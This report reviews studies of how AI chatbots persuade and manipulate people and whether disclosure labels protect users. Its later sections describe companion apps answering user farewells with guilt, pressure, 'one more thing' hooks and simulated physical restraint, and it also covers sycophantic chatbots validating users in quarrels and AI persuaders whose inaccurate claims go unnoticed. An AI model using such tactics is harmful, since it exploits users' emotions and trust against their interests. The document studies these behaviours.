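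Two other experiments found no clear protection from knowing a chatbot's aim. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had a language model argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 in the standard conversation, and by 9.1 points when the researchers first told people that the AI would try to change their minds. With only 132 people in the second group, the study could have missed a sizeable reduction in the effect, but the researchers estimated a probability of 97 per cent or more that at least half of it remained.

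In Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund, and lowered it by almost 30 when it promoted the worse one. It had just as much influence when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed that the bank had an interest in the choice.

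The disclosures that worked gave people a reason to think the chatbot was hiding something or leaving something out. Telling people only that it was meant to change their minds, or that its owner stood to gain, did not detectably help. This difference could explain all of these results, including why learning which side the model was on made no difference to Orchinik and Rand's participants. But the experiments also differed in subject, and people may be harder to make wary about conspiracy theories and funds than about politics.

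### Fluent claims that people cannot check

A warning would be most useful if it made people check what a chatbot tells them, but this is hard to do in the middle of a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human persuaders. The models shifted people's views on British policies 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale than champion debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

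Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI and human persuaders but didn't vary how they were labelled, so their results can't show how much knowing that a persuader is a machine protects people. The results do suggest that it might not protect them much, because the AI's advantage may depend partly on how much it writes and how quickly. The AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. People found this restricted AI more human-like than the unrestricted one, but it persuaded them less.

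The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how many claims it can fit into a conversation, not from seeming human. If so, reminding people that it isn't human would not affect the main source of its influence.

People were also very poor at noticing false claims. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

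Most of the influence faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's political views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Political persuasion differs from emotional manipulation. A chatbot that lists reasons to build more housing may mislead people, but they don't have to care about the chatbot for this to work. In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, some models used emotional appeals, and there was no sign that the warning worked differently against them. But appealing to people's feelings about their neighbourhood is different from appealing to their feelings for the chatbot.

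### A chatbot that takes the user's side

Advice about a quarrel is closer to the emotional conversations many people have with chatbots. Language models tend to agree with and flatter their users, which researchers call sycophancy. This can be comforting, but earlier experiments found that a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether a warning would reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence on people. They recruited 2,800 people to discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and included 2,610 of them in the final analysis. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified.

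A quarter of the participants saw no banner above the chat. Another quarter saw a banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". The third group saw a warning that the chatbot may "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The last group saw the same warning and a statement that such behaviour had harmed people's relationships and wellbeing.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, with effects of about *d* = 0.1 to 0.2. But they had little or no effect on how convinced people were that they had been in the right, or on how willing they were to apologise or make things better.

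Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change how people see the chatbot but not its influence on them. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because the strongest warning had almost the same size of effect on both. It lowered ratings of the chatbot's objectivity by *d* = 0.11, which was statistically significant, and people's belief that they were right by *d* = 0.09, which was not.

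The researchers had also decided in advance to treat the influence as unchanged only if the plausible range excluded an improvement of 0.15. For people's belief that they were right, the range for the strongest warning reached 0.20, so the result did not meet that criterion. The warnings helped very little, if at all, but the experiment does not show that they had no effect.

It also had no group that talked to a more critical chatbot, so it doesn't show how much influence the warnings could have removed.

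The warnings had no detectable effect on how much people felt that the chatbot understood, validated and cared for them, although they had just been warned in the banner that it might validate them whatever they had done. This fits the earlier evidence that people respond to supportive words even when they have doubts about the source.

A general warning about flattery is also hard to act on. People who learn that a chatbot is promoting a policy know which way to adjust, but those who learn that it may agree with them "even when you are wrong" still don't know whether they are wrong. Most people who tell a chatbot about a quarrel already think they have a point. To judge its advice, they would need to hear the other side, which the chatbot doesn't give them.

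Trust ratings are therefore a poor measure of how well people are protected. People can say they trust a chatbot less and still follow its advice, and the students who gave a rude chatbot high trust ratings might not have relied on it for anything.

### When users say goodbye

Some companion chatbots directly put emotional pressure on their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. Users can just close the program, but many say goodbye first. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11 and 23 per cent included a farewell, and the share could exceed half among the longest.

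The researchers tested six popular companion apps with 200 farewells each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a goodbye from a prepared list. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative.

| App | Manipulative answers to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
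| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Companions also implied that they would suffer if abandoned, pressed the user for an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss by leaving. Some wrote as if they could physically stop the user from going, and a few ignored the goodbye.

De Freitas and colleagues report that 37 per cent of the answers were manipulative, excluding those from Flourish, a wellbeing app. Across all six apps, the figure is 31 per cent (374 of 1,200). The apps were answering a simulated user after a very short chat, so real users with long histories may encounter manipulation more or less often.

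The figures also don't show that the companies planned this behaviour. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character with a possessive personality may object to a goodbye even if nobody instructed it to keep people online. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour comes from the developers' instructions or from the models' training. Either way, companies that earn money from advertising and subscriptions have little financial reason to remove it.

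To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", which they knew was an AI companion. Each person then had to send a farewell, and received either an ordinary goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could then click a button to end the conversation or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's answer | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
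|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 | 0.2 |
| Hinted at something the user would miss | 98 | 3.6 |
| "Grabbed" the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 | 1.5 |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 |
| Said it existed only for the user | 42 | 0.9 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, so knowing that Jessie was a machine did not fully protect them. The paper's summary reports that engagement rose by up to 14 times, but people sent so few messages after an ordinary goodbye that a small increase produces a large multiple. The most effective tactic kept people less than a minute and a half longer than the ordinary goodbye did.

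These people may also have had little desire to leave, since they said goodbye only because the researchers told them to. Someone who needed to leave might have ignored Jessie.

The most effective message was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it were curious, and most of them would probably have asked a human what the thing was. They didn't look forward to continuing the conversation any more than people who got an ordinary goodbye. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed after any of the messages, although some seemed designed to cause it. Trying to make someone feel guilty may have little effect after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion, and the experiment can't show how well it would work on someone who had confided in the same companion for a year.

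Some people also stayed in the conversation because they were angry and wanted to object, and others stayed out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative message. In about 43 per cent of these, the person replied politely, and in 75 per cent they repeated that they were leaving. One person reassured the chatbot with "You take care of yourself too". People have long shown computers the same politeness, but here it gave the program another chance to keep them talking.

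Another experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the promise of "one more thing" worked as well after 5 minutes of conversation as after 15, so this tactic, at least, doesn't need a close relationship.

Some of the tactics could also drive customers away. De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people a short exchange with an imaginary companion app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it. The average rating was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 74 after the companion grabbed the user's arm, and 70 after it said that it existed only for the user. The hint about one more thing did not raise the rating, which averaged 43.

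People rated that hint as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet apparently didn't mind it enough to leave. A company that kept only this tactic could therefore hold people's attention without much risk of a backlash. But these people were judging a few lines about someone else's conversation, and they might feel differently if it happened to them every night.

None of these experiments tested whether a warning helps people leave. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026), a study of chatbots that promote sustainable behaviour, cites research in which people seldom noticed manipulative messages but complied less when a warning appeared at the right moment. A notice next to a chatbot's plea to stay, explaining that such messages keep people online longer, might work better than a general label at the top of the screen.

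### What the law requires

Most of the rules cover what the chatbot is but not what it is trying to do. In 2017 Skowron and colleagues proposed, as a "minimal rule", that programs responding to people's emotions should openly identify themselves, so that users would know about the influence. They feared that political or commercial groups might otherwise use such programs to stir up emotions online, until people no longer trusted what they read there. They also wanted something like informed consent, which would require people to know more than that they were talking to a machine.

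Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain. It requires companies that provide chatbots to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious from the context. This was evidently obvious to most people in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

Two American states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. New York's, which took effect in November 2025, requires the operator to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation (but no more than once a day) and at least every three hours if it continues.

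California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Operators must always tell users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and must remind them of this and suggest a break at least every three hours. Both states also require operators to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide.

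None of these notices has to state what the chatbot is meant to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require an advertisement to name its sponsor and, if it uses personal data to target people, to explain how. A similar rule for chatbots would depend on companies honestly describing the instructions they give their chatbots, so the researchers argue that the disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

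The AI Act bans some manipulation, but only where it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. De Freitas and colleagues think the farewell tactics fit the Act's description of manipulation. An extra minute of conversation would hardly count as significant harm by itself, but a regulator might find such harm if an app used these tactics every night on a depressed teenager.

### Do reminders help or hurt?

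The best argument for repeated reminders is that people can know they are talking to a machine without keeping it in mind, as Richard Dawkins did when he talked to Claude. A label at the start doesn't help with this, but a reminder three hours later might. The reminder also interrupts a long session, which may be useful whatever the message says. Forgetting could also become riskier over time, because people who talk to a chatbot about personal matters become more willing to confide in it.

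Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health, have objected that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may fail or even do harm. Most people who use a companion chatbot already know what it is. Telling isolated users again that their only confidant isn't a person could make them feel more alone.

Some evidence bears on the first part of this objection. In Ibrahim's experiment, a banner stating that the chatbot was not human stayed on the screen for the whole conversation and had no detectable effect. The banner in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did not change people's opinions either. The message that the laws require after three hours is harder to overlook than a constant banner, which people soon stop noticing. But these results give little reason to expect much protection from it.

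The evidence on whether reminders cause harm is weaker. Ibrahim's banner did not make people feel less understood or cared for, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that theirs changed people's warmth towards the chatbot by no more than about 5 points out of 100, if at all. These results count against the idea that a reminder spoils the conversation for most people. However, neither experiment focused on lonely people or measured loneliness, and no participant was talking to a companion chatbot they had used for months. A reminder could still upset the few users who depend most on the chatbot.

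The experiments in which an AI label made people feel worse don't settle the question either, because people who never believed they were talking to a human have no such belief for a reminder to take away.

A trial could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to receive no reminders, the reminders that New York requires, or a message about the chatbot's purpose, such as that the company earns more when users stay longer. It would need to follow them for several months and report the results for isolated users separately. It would need about 400 isolated users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a small effect on their loneliness (*d* = 0.2).

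Lawmakers can also regulate what chatbots do, so that less depends on users' vigilance. A New York bill that Ibrahim and colleagues cite does this for minors by prohibiting companion features considered unsafe for them. Ibrahim's team suggests building chatbots that ask questions about a quarrel, or offer more than one view of it, before taking the user's side. The farewell tactics should be easier to remove, since the companion app Flourish evidently works without them and used none in response to 200 goodbyes.
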